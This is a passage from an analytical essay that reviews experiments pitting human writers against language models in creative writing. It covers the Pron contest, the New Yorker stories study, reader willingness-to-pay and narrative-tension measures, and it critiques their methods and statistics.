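Chu and Liu's results on absorption differ from those at Villanova, where ChatGPT's stories scored higher. Chu and Liu used narratives designed to persuade, while Sears and Weisberg used short fiction, and the models may also have differed. But each team used only three human stories and three AI stories, and with so few stories, two experiments can easily get opposite results even with the same kinds of readers and models.

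### Paying to read the ending

A reader who disapproves of AI can give a story a low rating without giving anything up, and still want to know how it ends. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) therefore tested whether a label changes what people will give up to keep reading. Their IZA Institute of Labor Economics discussion paper reports on 654 Americans recruited through Prolific in December 2024.

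All participants read a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed American author, and then the same story. GPT-4 had written the story in Brown's style. It was under a thousand words long and was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half of the participants learned that ChatGPT was the author, while the others believed they were reading Brown's unpublished work.

The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student who had used AI for ideas. Participants then said how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend typing out a text for it. Abel and Johnson used a method that rewards honesty:

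1. The participant names a maximum price, say 20 cents.
2. The computer draws a price at random.
3. If the drawn price is 20 cents or less, the participant pays the drawn price and reads the ending. Otherwise the participant pays nothing and doesn't read it.

The maximum determines whether the sale goes through but does not affect the price. Someone may miss an ending they would have paid for if they name too low a figure, or overpay if they name too high a figure.

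| Measure | Difference when readers believed ChatGPT was the author |
|---|---|
| Index of seven quality ratings | 0.28 standard deviations lower |
| Money offered for the ending | 0.2 cents, about 1% (*p* = 0.86) |
| Work offered for the ending | 0.04 minutes, about 2% (*p* = 0.74) |
| Time spent reading | About 2% less, not statistically significant |

Ratings dropped most for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But people offered almost the same amount of money (about 18 cents on average) and time for the ending under either label.

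Abel and Johnson conclude that a professed bias against AI may be a poor guide to what people will pay. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because quality ratings and offers were only loosely linked. Participants whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered just 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should cut the average offer by about 0.28 × 4.8 ≈ 1.3 cents. The reported *p*-value implies that the standard error of the comparison of offers was roughly 1.1 cents, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of that size. It does rule out a large effect, and Abel and Johnson put the limit at 0.18 standard deviations.

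The design may also have made the two groups' offers more similar. Participants set their offers with a slider that started at a preset value, and people often stay near a starting point. They had also read half of the story by then, so curiosity about the ending may have outweighed any doubts about its author.

When asked afterward, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Among those who favored human writing, readers who thought ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.5 standard deviations lower than readers who thought Brown had, but offered about as much for the ending. The gap in ratings may be exaggerated, because participants stated their preference after seeing the label and the story. A reader who had just disliked a story labeled as ChatGPT's would be more likely to claim a preference for human authors.

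The subject of the story may have mattered too. Readers who thought ChatGPT was the author were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect the professor to use AI for his own writing. The label changed what they thought the story was about, and it might have less effect on a story unrelated to writing or AI. The labels also compared ChatGPT with a named and praised author, so part of the gap in ratings may reflect Brown's reputation rather than a general preference for human authors.

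Abel and Johnson also point out that their participants had already started the story when they made their offers. In a bookshop, a reader who dislikes AI would see the label on the cover and might never open the book.

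## Patricio Pron against GPT-4 in Spanish and English

The experiments with author labels used lay readers and only a few stories. In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) gave the same sixty assignments to Patricio Pron, an award-winning novelist, and GPT-4, one of the strongest language models of the day. Literary experts then judged the results without knowing who had written them, and scored Pron much higher on every quality they rated.

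The human writer, Patricio Pron, was born in Rosario, Argentina, in 1975. The literary magazine *Granta* put him on its 2010 list of 22 outstanding young Spanish-language authors, and he won the Alfaguara Prize for a novel in 2019. He was curious about AI, and the team found him easier to recruit than expected. The model was the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. When other models such as Claude 3 Opus came out during the experiment, the team tried them, saw no clear advantage and kept GPT-4.

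### Sixty titles and one prompt

Pron and GPT-4 each proposed thirty titles for films that do not exist. Each then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the sixty titles. Pron wrote in Spanish. GPT-4 wrote one set in Spanish and a different set in English, from titles that the team had translated by hand. That made 180 texts.

The first part of GPT-4's instructions described an experiment that would compare its creative writing with that of a prestigious novelist, Patricio Pron. GPT-4 had to write synopses for films that did not exist. The synopses had to be creative, appeal to both critics and the general audience, and "have literary value in and of themselves". This part ended with a short biography of Pron, covering his birthplace, date of birth, *Granta* selection and prize. The second part gave the title, the instruction "Please write a synopsis of about 600 words for that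 title", and a request that the text meet the earlier specifications.

The team gave Pron similar instructions and chose not to refine GPT-4's prompt, arguing that prompt engineering would turn the contest into a collaboration between person and machine. It did set the temperature to 1, the highest value at which GPT-4's texts were always grammatical. The result therefore applies to what GPT-4 wrote from a plain request, and a better prompt might have produced better texts.

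### The Boden rubric and the six judges

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. By this definition, a page of random words may be new and surprising but is not creative, because it has no value.

The team's rubric combines newness and surprise into originality, and defines value as attractiveness, meaning how much a text engages and satisfies readers. Judges scored the originality and attractiveness of the title, the style and the theme (which includes the plot) from 0 to 3. The rubric describes each score in words. For originality of style, 0 means formulaic and completely conventional, and 3 means highly original, with a voice of the writer's own. Judges also rated overall creativity, whether they would choose the text for an anthology of such synopses, and whether its author probably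 had a recognizable voice.

Six experts each scored 120 texts, 60 by Pron and 60 by GPT-4, totaling about 72,000 words. Three of them, a literary critic who teaches language and literature and two writers who teach creative writing, read everything in Spanish. The other three, two lecturers in translation and a professional translator, read Pron's texts in Spanish and GPT-4's in English. Marco and colleagues paid all six €25 an hour. The judging was blind, but the judges knew a machine might be involved because the questionnaire included a question about whether each text came from an amateur, an established writer or an AI.

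### Pron's lead

| Quality (0 to 3) | Pron | GPT-4 in Spanish | GPT-4 in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of style | 1.70 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Attractiveness of theme | 1.47 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Originality of style | 1.70 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Originality of theme | 1.61 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Overall creativity | 1.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Fit for an anthology | 1.53 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Own voice | 1.88 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

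GPT-4's average score stayed below 1 on every quality in both languages, while Pron's was never below 1.47. Pron led by roughly 1.1 points on creativity, which is large given that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8. The judges called his texts quite or very creative 73% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4's Spanish texts and 13% for its English ones. They gave the top creativity score to Pron in 88 of 360 verdicts and to GPT-4 in 11 of 360, and no GPT-4 text received it more than once.

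The team also tested whether the judges' idea of creativity matched Boden's. After allowing for differences between titles and between judges, it fitted this equation to the scores:

creativity ≈ 0.25 + 0.18 × attractiveness of style + 0.15 × attractiveness of theme + 0.33 × originality of style + 0.33 × originality of theme

Both of Boden's ingredients contribute to predicted creativity. One extra point on both originality scores raises it by 0.66, and one extra point on both attractiveness scores raises it by 0.33. However, originality and attractiveness were strongly correlated (0.78). A judge who gave higher scores on everything to the texts they liked would produce much the same pattern, so the scores are fairly weak support for Boden's account.

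### Is GPT-4 better in English?

The table's two GPT-4 columns can't be compared directly, because a different panel scored each one. Both panels read the same sixty texts by Pron, so Marco and colleagues used those as a baseline. For each judge and title, they subtracted Pron's score from GPT-4's, then compared the size of this gap in Spanish and English.

| Quality | Pron's lead over GPT-4 in Spanish | Pron's lead over GPT-4 in English | Corrected *p* |
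|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of style | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.0006 |
| Attractiveness of theme | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Originality of style | 1.45 | 0.96 | under 0.0001 |
| Originality of theme | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Overall creativity | 1.31 | 0.87 | 0.0003 |
| Fit for an anthology | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.007 |
| Own voice | 1.54 | 0.80 | under 0.0001 |

Pron's lead over GPT-4 was smaller in English than in Spanish on all seven qualities. Five of these differences were still significant after a correction that multiplies each *p*-value by seven, the number of tests. The other two concern theme, which depends least on command of a language. The team concluded that GPT-4 wrote more creatively in English, probably because it had trained on far more English text.

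For overall creativity, this conclusion does not hold up well. Adding Pron's lead to GPT-4's own score shows what each panel gave Pron:

| Overall creativity | Spanish panel | Bilingual panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 (in Spanish) | 0.76 (in English) |
| Pron's lead | 1.31 | 0.87 |
| Pron, same texts for both panels | 2.25 | 1.63 |

GPT-4's creativity score was higher in Spanish than in English, and nine of its eleven top marks were for Spanish texts. Pron's lead was larger in Spanish only because the Spanish panel rated his texts 0.62 points higher than the bilingual panel did.

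Subtracting one writer's score from the other's removes the effect of a judge's generosity if it raises both scores equally. It does not help if one panel uses more of the scale or admires Pron more. Two creative writing teachers and a critic may well respond to an ironic literary novelist differently from three translation specialists. The significance tests don't account for this risk because they treat the sixty titles as the sample, and each panel had only three judges.

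The evidence is better for style and voice. GPT-4's score for having its own voice rose from 0.48 in Spanish to 0.92 in English. Pron's lead on this measure shrank by 0.74 points, of which 0.44 came from GPT-4's higher score and the rest from lower scores for Pron. GPT-4 also scored higher in English for attractiveness of style, originality of style and fit for an anthology. A stronger test would have the same bilingual judges score GPT-4's texts in both languages.

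Every English text was by GPT-4, which also gave the bilingual judges an obvious clue to authorship. On average they were no better at naming the author than the Spanish panel, which suggests that they made little use of it. The team expected an even larger gap in languages with less text online. Other experimenters have since tried Italian and Japanese.

### Whose titles?

The judges liked Pron's titles much better than GPT-4's. They gave GPT-4's titles the lowest score 38% to 51% of the time, depending on the quality being rated, and Pron's 6% to 15% of the time. Pron's titles include *The last journey of Santiago Calatrava* (a Spanish architect), *Mental illness three days a week* and *Who killed Patricio Pron?* GPT-4's include *Echoes of a lost dream*, *Echoes of the future* and *The echo of silenced voices*, as well as two titles that mention shadows and two that mention whispers.

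GPT-4 wrote better texts for Pron's titles than for its own. The judges scored them higher on every quality:

| Quality | Change in GPT-4's score with Pron's titles | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Originality of style | +57% | 0.01 |
| Fit for an anthology | +45% | 0.01 |
| Own voice | +30% | 0.03 |
| Attractiveness of style | +30% | 0.06 |

The *p*-value was 0.04 for attractiveness of theme and 0.15 for overall creativity. The team did not correct these tests as it did the language tests. Multiplying the smallest values by six, the number of tests reported, gives about 0.06, just short of significance. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a title like *The last journey of Santiago Calatrava*, with its character and event, gives a writer much more to work with than *Echoes of a lost dream*.

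The percentages also make the effect look larger than it was, because GPT-4 started so low. Its score for originality of style averaged about 0.5 over both languages, so a rise of 57% means going from about 0.39 with its own titles to 0.61 with Pron's. Pron averaged 1.70, so his titles closed about a sixth of the gap.

Marco and colleagues think that even a short title from a writer may be enough to call the story co-authored. That seems generous for a gain of this size. A fairer conclusion is that prompts help partly through the ideas in them, and that GPT-4 was poor at coming up with its own. Because the experiment varied only the title, it can't show how much GPT-4 would gain from longer guidance or sample texts.

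The titles made little difference to Pron's scores, and GPT-4's weaker titles may even have helped him. He scored 10% higher for originality of theme, 6% higher for originality of style and 9% higher for creativity with GPT-4's titles. He told the team that he disliked them and tried to take them "in completely different directions".

Pron's best-rated text, which averaged 2.29, was written for GPT-4's title *Fragments of an invisible yesterday*. In it, Walt Disney's descendants thaw him out to run the company. He wanders around his mansion leaving puddles, credits Darth Vader with inventing the iPhone, and ends up planning a theme park where lively protest marches lead visitors from one shopping mall to the next.

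GPT-4's highest-rated texts in both languages were written for Pron's titles. The English one, *Don't tell mom*, averaged 1.43, below Pron's typical score. A sixteen-year-old on the coast of Maine finds an antique key under the floorboards a year after her mother vanished, and sets out with her brothers to learn what happened. They agree to keep the search from their father, so the title hardly fits. The text ends by explaining that the film is about "loss, resilience, and the indomitable spirit of family". Sears and Weisberg's lay readers may have liked how ChatGPT stated the theme outright, but doing so probably lowered GPT-4's scores with these judges.

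### How far the result reaches

Sixty texts are enough to measure the gap between Pron and GPT-4 on this task, but they come from a single human writer. Another prize-winning novelist might be less inventive in 600 words or appeal less to these judges. Marco and colleagues list the use of one writer among the study's limitations in their 2025 reanalysis of the data.

The form also matters, because a 600-word synopsis leaves out some things that novelists do well, such as dialogue and scenes, and some that models do badly, such as keeping track of a plot over a longer text. It rewards a quick succession of ideas, which suits Pron's satire. GPT-4 often wrote something closer to film publicity, telling readers that the story "promises a journey that is both haunting and profoundly moving". That is reasonable in a synopsis meant to appeal to audiences, but it is poor literary writing.

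In the earlier experiment, which also used film synopses, BART's texts beat the published ones on most qualities. The team interprets the different results to mean that a model can match average writers far more easily than the best ones. That may be right, but the judges also changed, from business students to literary experts, and the BART synopses were much shorter. To show how much of Pron's lead depends on expert taste, lay readers would have to score his texts and GPT-4's, which the team names as a next step.

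The experts recognized Pron's texts reliably from the start, and over the 120 texts they also got better at recognizing GPT-4's. This could have lowered GPT-4's scores in two ways. Judges may mark down a text they recognize as machine-written, as many readers do when a text is labeled that way. And a plot device that seems original in one synopsis will seem stale by the thirtieth, although an editor who reads a lot of a model's work would have the same experience.

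Bias against writing that judges recognized as a machine's is unlikely to explain most of Pron's lead. Abel and Johnson's readers rated a story 0.28 standard deviations lower when they believed ChatGPT had written it, while Pron's lead on creativity was about 1.4 standard deviations. Experts may react more strongly than lay readers, but they would have to react about five times as strongly to explain the whole lead. The data from the Pron contest are public, so anyone can check whether GPT-4's scores fell as the judges got better at recognizing its writing.

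### No rerun with a newer model

Nobody appears to have repeated the contest with a newer model. In October 2025 members of the team were still presenting the original experiment, according to the program of a seminar on AI in the classroom at Universidad Complutense de Madrid (2025). As with the pterodactyl experiment, a rerun would need new assignments, because the original ones are online.

In 2024, the team thought the gap was too large for GPT-4's rivals of the time to close. Its preprint also predicted that larger models alone would probably never match a top novelist, but the abstract of the published version omits this prediction. The team argued that language models tend toward cliché because they favor likely continuations of a text, while a good writer can choose an unlikely phrase that carries meaning. An experiment with one model can't test a claim about what larger models will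 do. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a story-writing tool developed with writers, reports that newer models' creative writing appears to be improving, though readers have tended to find text from zero-shot prompts inferior to human writing.

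## New Yorker stories and the effect of greater length

The texts in the Pron contest were synopses of about 600 words. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared complete stories averaging about 1,400 words. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3, three of the strongest models of 2023, wrote the other 36. Creative writing experts put every story through fourteen yes-or-no tests. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests, and the best model's stories passed 30%.

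The magazine's stories ran from 1,000 to 2,400 words and appeared between August 2020 and May 2023. Their authors include Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarized each plot in one sentence, and people checked the summaries. Each model then wrote a "New Yorker-style story" from every summary, with the original's word count as the minimum. This produced twelve groups of four stories, and the stories in each group shared a plot.

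Some summaries gave the models much more to work with than others. One is about a new mother who leaves the hospital with a baby she knows is not hers, and feels inexplicably happy about it. Another, for a story called "Listening for the Click", names four characters and describes the story as "a journey of introspection, betrayal, love, and personal growth". The second summary is itself clichéd, so clichés in a story based on it are largely a result of the prompt. In a preliminary check, telling the models that they were expert fiction writers made no appreciable difference, and neither did showing them a story from the magazine.

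### Fourteen yes-or-no tests

The tests adapt Ellis Paul Torrance's 1966 test of creative thinking, which scores people on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Chakrabarty's team asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would look for each of these qualities in a short story. The eight proposed 126 measures, which the team grouped into fourteen questions.

A story passes one question if its ending feels "natural and earned" rather than arbitrary or abrupt. It passes another if it has subtext, a second level of meaning beneath the surface. The team's example is Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a couple discuss an abortion without ever naming it. A story in which the characters explain their feelings to each other in full sentences would fail the subtext question.

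A story's score is the number of tests it passes. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests, but their total scores correlated at 0.69. Two judges might disagree about whether a story has a good ending but still agree that it passes about four tests.

The tests lean toward the kind of fiction that *The New Yorker* publishes. The eight advisers refined their measures while reading a story from the magazine. Some questions reward several points of view or an unusual form, which a good adventure story may not need. The team says that its advisers' background in "highbrow" literary fiction may have biased the tests.

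### Ten judges and a gap of 55 points

Ten other experts judged the stories. Four taught creative writing at American universities, two were literary agents and four were writers with an MFA. A judge read the four stories in a group in random order, without authors' names, and answered the fourteen questions about each, giving a reason for every answer. The judge then ranked the stories and guessed whether each was by an experienced writer, an amateur or an AI. Three judges read each group, which gave 36 rankings and 2,016 answers.

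| Share of verdicts that were "yes" | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 8% | 53% | 61% | 94% |
| Ending | 8% | 19% | 33% | 92% |
| Free of clichés | 3% | 44% | 19% | 92% |
| Character development | 8% | 17% | 17% | 61% |
| Original form | 3% | 8% | 0% | 64% |
| Subtext | 3% | 11% | 6% | 89% |
| All fourteen tests | 9% | 28% | 30% | 85% |

A typical *New Yorker* story passed about twelve tests, a GPT-4 or Claude story about four, and a GPT-3.5 story about one. The judges put the magazine's story first in 32 of the 36 rankings, compared with nine expected by chance. Twelve plots is a small sample, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be luck.

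The gap is hard to interpret because the comparison was so unequal. Professional writers wrote the human stories and an editor picked them for a famous magazine, while each model had one attempt at each plot. The team considered adding stories by amateurs but decided against it, partly because of the cost. It also cited an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers use a language model for their tasks. The study therefore can't show whether a hobbyist from r/WritingPrompts would have scored nearer to Murakami or to GPT-4. It has the same confound as the Pron contest, in which both the writer and the judges were experts.

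The judging was also not fully blind, because judges could often recognize the AI stories. They attributed more than 80% of the stories by the two GPT models to an AI, though they more often attributed Claude's to an amateur. On average, a judge read 3.6 groups of stories, including about eleven by AI, which was enough to notice repeated words. One remembered an "inky sky" and the word "etched". Another thought that two AI models had written stories in each group, when there were three.

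The three models also judged the stories using the tests. Their average agreement with the experts' majority verdict (kappa) was between −0.01 and 0.04, no better than chance.

### Rewriting until the story was long enough

When Chakrabarty's team asked models for a story of a given length, they typically wrote one that was 20–50% too short. The team worried that this would distort the scores, since evaluators of summaries tend to prefer longer ones. It therefore sent each short draft back to the model with the requested and actual word counts and asked for a rewrite "to make it longer". The team repeated this until the draft was within 200 words of the length of the original New Yorker story, which took up to twenty rounds.

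The second prompt asked for more words, not for another scene, a complication or a deeper character, and a model can add words by describing the same events at greater length. Several of the judges' complaints fit this. One described stories that spiraled into repetition, as if the writer "got stuck". Another wrote that after the climax the falling action kept falling and then "just plateaus until the thing finally ends". A model might well write this way when it has to extend a story that already has an ending.

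The pass rates fit the padding explanation less well. Padding should hurt pacing most, yet GPT-4 and Claude both did better on pacing than on any of the other thirteen tests. They did worst on original form and subtext, and it seems unlikely that rewriting a 900-word draft removed subtext it once had. One judge also complained that one of the models kept ending its stories abruptly, which is the opposite of padding.

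Lengthening may even have helped the models, because a thin draft has less sensory detail, which one of the fourteen tests covers. Experts could have checked this by judging the first drafts alongside the lengthened ones, but they judged only the lengthened ones. The result applies to GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 writing under this procedure, and nobody knows how many points the procedure added or took away.

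### Telling 5,000-word stories apart

Two studies from 2026 used newer models and longer texts. Neither measured which stories readers prefer.

*StoryScope* started from 10,272 published short stories by people. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated a writing prompt that might have led to it. Five models then wrote a story for every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The 61,608 stories by people and models average 4,753 words. The people's stories average 6,418, so the models' must average about 4,400, three times the length of the stories in the *New Yorker* experiment.

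The researchers wanted to know whether human and model stories differ in how they are told, apart from their wording. GPT-5.1 compared a sample of 600 stories and proposed questions that might distinguish the two, such as how explicitly a story states its theme, from 1 to 5, and how often the narrative jumps in time. The team merged duplicates, leaving 304 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them for every story. The team then removed the 47 questions about style and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, on the answers to the other 257.

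The classifier had a macro-F1 of 93.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of stories labeled human that really are, and recall, the share of human stories that the classifier finds.

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for AI stories. The researchers needed it because five out of six test stories were by models. A program that called everything AI would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 45%, the average of 91% for AI stories and 0 for human ones.

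The classifier again scored 93.2% on the smaller test set with matched lengths, so it was relying on differences in the storytelling, not just on people's stories being longer. The models' stories explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. The people's stories move around in time more, leave the main character's choices morally ambiguous, and differ more from one another.

The study didn't ask people to judge the stories, and readers may enjoy a trait that identifies a story as a model's, as Weisberg suggested about ChatGPT's habit of stating its theme. *StoryScope* shows that 2026 models still do this in stories of nearly 5,000 words, but not whether readers still like it at that length.

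### How long the ending stays open

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured narrative tension by asking how early a reader could guess the ending. Their measure works in four steps:

1. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the story up to the end of some sentence.
2. It predicts the ending 100 times.
3. A second model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with what actually happens in the rest of the story.
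4. The share of wrong predictions is the score at that sentence. The story's score is the average over all the sentences tested.

If 85 of the 100 predictions are wrong, the score is 0.85, and the ending is still wide open at that point.

The team applied this to 261 *New Yorker* stories from 1945 to 2019, two collections of amateur stories, and 320 stories by ten models that did well on a creative writing benchmark. Each model wrote 32 stories from a single prompt.

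| Stories | Average length in words | Score over the whole story | Score in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3,365 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Amateurs, writing workshop collection | 1,411 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Amateurs, public website | 2,612 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Ten models | 1,367 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

The difference is largest near the end. After four-fifths of the story, about 61 of 100 guesses about a *New Yorker* story are still wrong, compared with 22 for a model's story.

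The magazine's stories are also two and a half times as long, and a longer story may have more room for surprises. Sui's team checked this in several ways. The amateur stories from the public website are much longer than the workshop ones but score lower overall, so length alone doesn't produce the ranking. The team also fitted an equation that predicts a story's score from its length and its source. Reduced to the two groups that matter here, it reads:

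score ≈ 0.745 + 0.022 × length − 0.101 if a model wrote the story

Length is measured in standard deviations above or below the average word count. The gap between New Yorker stories and the models' stories is 0.135, and it falls to 0.101 at equal length, so length accounts for about a quarter of it. The team also sorted all the stories into four bands by length. In every band, the last fifth of the New Yorker stories had the highest score and the last fifth of the models' stories had the lowest.

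These checks are sound, but they included few long model stories. The median length of the 320 model stories was 1,102 words. Only about 45 of them (14%) were between 2,000 and 3,000 words long, and GPT-5.2 wrote 23 of those. The comparison therefore shows that *New Yorker* stories keep their endings open longer than model stories of equal length, but it gives little evidence of how most models would do over 3,000 words.

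It is even weaker evidence about quality. The same benchmark's model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had scored GPT-5.2's stories above the magazine's, 83.8 to 78.6 out of 100. Sui and colleagues thought this implausible, and they count it in favor of their own measure that it ranks the magazine first. That is a reasonable way to choose a measure, but it assumes *The New Yorker*'s stories are better, so the measure can't then be evidence that they are. The team also points out that an incoherent story would be hard to predict. Five humanities scholars rated some of the stories for tension, and their ratings tended to rise with the score, but they rated only six stories, all by models.

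Not every reader wants an open ending, either. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) gives the example of the romance novel, whose readers know from the start that the couple will end up together but not how two such incompatible people will get there. A measure based only on the outcome could give a good romance a low score.

The instructions made a considerable difference here too. Sui's team had a model analyze an existing short story scene by scene, adapt the analysis into a detailed plan for a new story, and write from the plan. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score in the last fifth of the story from 0.14 to 0.34, still well below the New Yorker stories' 0.61. The models' tendency to give the ending away therefore comes partly from prompts that simply ask for a story.

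### Contests at 2,000 words or more

Lawrence predicted that people would easily win at novella length, and others have given reasons to expect the same. Elkins argues that a plot turn in good fiction has to surprise the reader when it comes and seem inevitable afterwards. A model that writes from beginning to end without revising cannot easily arrange this over a long narrative. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, from October 2025, uses short excerpts partly on the ground that a model could not yet balance coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words. These arguments are plausible, and a blind contest with long stories would test them.

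Nobody seems to have published a contest in 2025 or 2026 in which human judges compared complete stories of 2,000 words or more by people with stories by models, without knowing who wrote them. The closest study is *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark* by Wang, Gao and colleagues, which collected long fiction in English and Chinese by people, by models and by the two together. People evaluated this fiction on ten measures and found notable disparities. But the benchmark's purpose is to work out how language models could grade long fiction, and it has no contest between matched stories.

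Readers have judged complete long works by AI, but not alongside comparable works by people. For *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people rated fifteen long stories that three AI methods had written from the same five openings. The methods' average scores were 84.5, 80.5 and 80.1 out of 100. *AutoFiction*, a platform with 41 AI-written books, collects readers' reviews and comments and records how long they read. The early feedback is mixed. Elkins's laboratory is studying complete AI-generated novels, but has so far published only a preliminary finding that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompt, the workflow and how the researchers access it.

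Few literary prizes allow AI. The best-documented one that does took place in 2024 at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where students could enter short stories written alone, by AI, or with AI's help. Park (2026), the head judge, describes the contest in *Creative Writing and AI*. Three literature professors read 41 entries without knowing how each was written. Sixteen were by people alone, four by AI alone and 21 by both.

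Rachel Chang used Claude 3 Sonnet to write the winning story. She asked the model what a robot would find interesting about stargazing, built a plot on its answers, drafted the story in a mixture of Chinese and English, had the model translate it, and revised the result. All four machine-only stories ranked in the middle. If that means the middle fourteen places, four entries drawn at random would all land there about one time in a hundred, so the machine stories were probably close to one another in quality.

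The judges were bad at spotting them. All three felt sure that a story about sea creatures who boast of going ashore owed a lot to AI, but a student had written it unaided over at least fifteen hours. The machine-written entry that Park quotes was called "Echoes of Steel and Flesh", a title similar to those GPT-4 listed in the Pron contest. Most of the entrants had practised creative writing for less than a year, so the contest suggests that the models of early 2024 could keep up with beginners, as the experiments with set tasks also found. It adds little about length, because Park doesn't say how long the stories were.

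Another contest, Unslop, accepted only AI-written fiction. In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic's first impression was that the winners were "not slop" but also not especially good, which the critic said is true of much human fiction too. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the essayist Gwern commented that many of the stories could be read as allegories about powerless AIs that deserve more autonomy, and that most of the judges missed this while reading the semifinalists.

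### A prize with a disputed winner

Entrants to the Commonwealth Short Story Prize must affirm that they wrote without AI, according to New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026). Some critics nevertheless believe that the 2026 prize accidentally became a contest between people and machines. The Free Press (2026) describes how readers and then a panel of five judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. After the announcement, people on social media alleged that AI had written one of the five stories.

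The Commonwealth Foundation reviewed the winners' drafts, notes and time-stamped documents and accepted the writers' statements that they had not used AI. Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*, citing the Guardian, reports that the accused story won the overall prize. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, disagrees with the foundation. Its *AI is writing prize winning fiction* reports strong signs of AI use in three of the five regional winners of 2026 and in the overall winner of 2025.

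Even if Pangram were right, this would not show that judges prefer AI stories, because nobody knows how many of the 7,806 entrants used AI. If 60% did, a random draw would produce three AI winners out of five on average, but if only 5% did, three would point to a strong preference. A researcher could estimate that share by running the detector on a sample of the losing entries, which the foundation holds.

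### Reading 8,000 words twice

Experiments with long texts are slow and expensive, but one team has shown that they are manageable. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen keen readers the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in English, each about 8,000 words or thirty pages long. Each opening came in two versions, the published translation by a professional and one by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 working together. Each reader read both versions of two openings, without knowing which was which, and said which they would rather continue. A day later they compared the same texts again in passages of about 300 words.

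After reading the full openings, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons. If they had no preference, they would still choose it at least that often about 10% of the time. With the short passages they preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons, which is statistically significant. The quality of the machine translation also varied more within a single book, which a test on one short excerpt could easily miss. Readers identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 attempts, which is close to guessing.

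This experiment tested translation, so it can't settle Lawrence's prediction. A novelist had already supplied the plot, the characters and every scene, which are what Elkins and Lawrence expect a model to get wrong. The method and its price would also apply to a test of original fiction. Readers earned $110 per novel for about four hours' work, and the whole experiment cost about $4,000.

At that rate, forty pairs of 8,000-word stories with two readers per pair would cost $8,800, before fees to the recruitment site. The human stories could come from magazines, as in the *New Yorker* study, so nobody would have to commission them. Ferstler's team chose books whose English translations came out in 2025 and 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. A contest of original stories would need the same precaution.

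## Writing graduates and models imitating fifty famous authors

In the *New Yorker* experiment, expert judges rejected nearly everything that prompted models wrote. Tuhin Chakrabarty, who led it, later tested with Jane Ginsburg of Columbia Law School and Paramveer Dhillon of the University of Michigan whether further training would change such verdicts. Their study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs with three language models. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author. Trained readers mostly preferred the human passages when the models were only prompted. After GPT-4o had been trained on an author's complete works, the same readers preferred its passages, by a wide margin for style and a narrow one for writing quality.

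The first version of the study, posted in October 2025, had 131 general readers. The latest version has 516, plus the 28 MFA-trained writers, who also acted as judges. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

The team chose an imitation task to find out whether a model trained on an author's books could write prose that readers would accept as a substitute. The question matters legally because American courts consider the harm to the market for the original when they decide whether copying a book is fair use.

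### Twenty samples and a ready-made scene

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose fifty authors, among them Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Stephen King, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. For each author, the team prepared a brief with twenty sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a passage by that author. Writers and models did not see the passage itself.

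The summaries were so detailed that writers had little to invent. The one for Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* includes the narrator's last phone call with her friend Reva, the television and video recorder the narrator buys on September 11 to tape the news, a woman resembling Reva who leaps from the North Tower, and the narrator's admiration for the woman's beauty and courage. The writer had to turn this into 250 words that sounded like Moshfegh.

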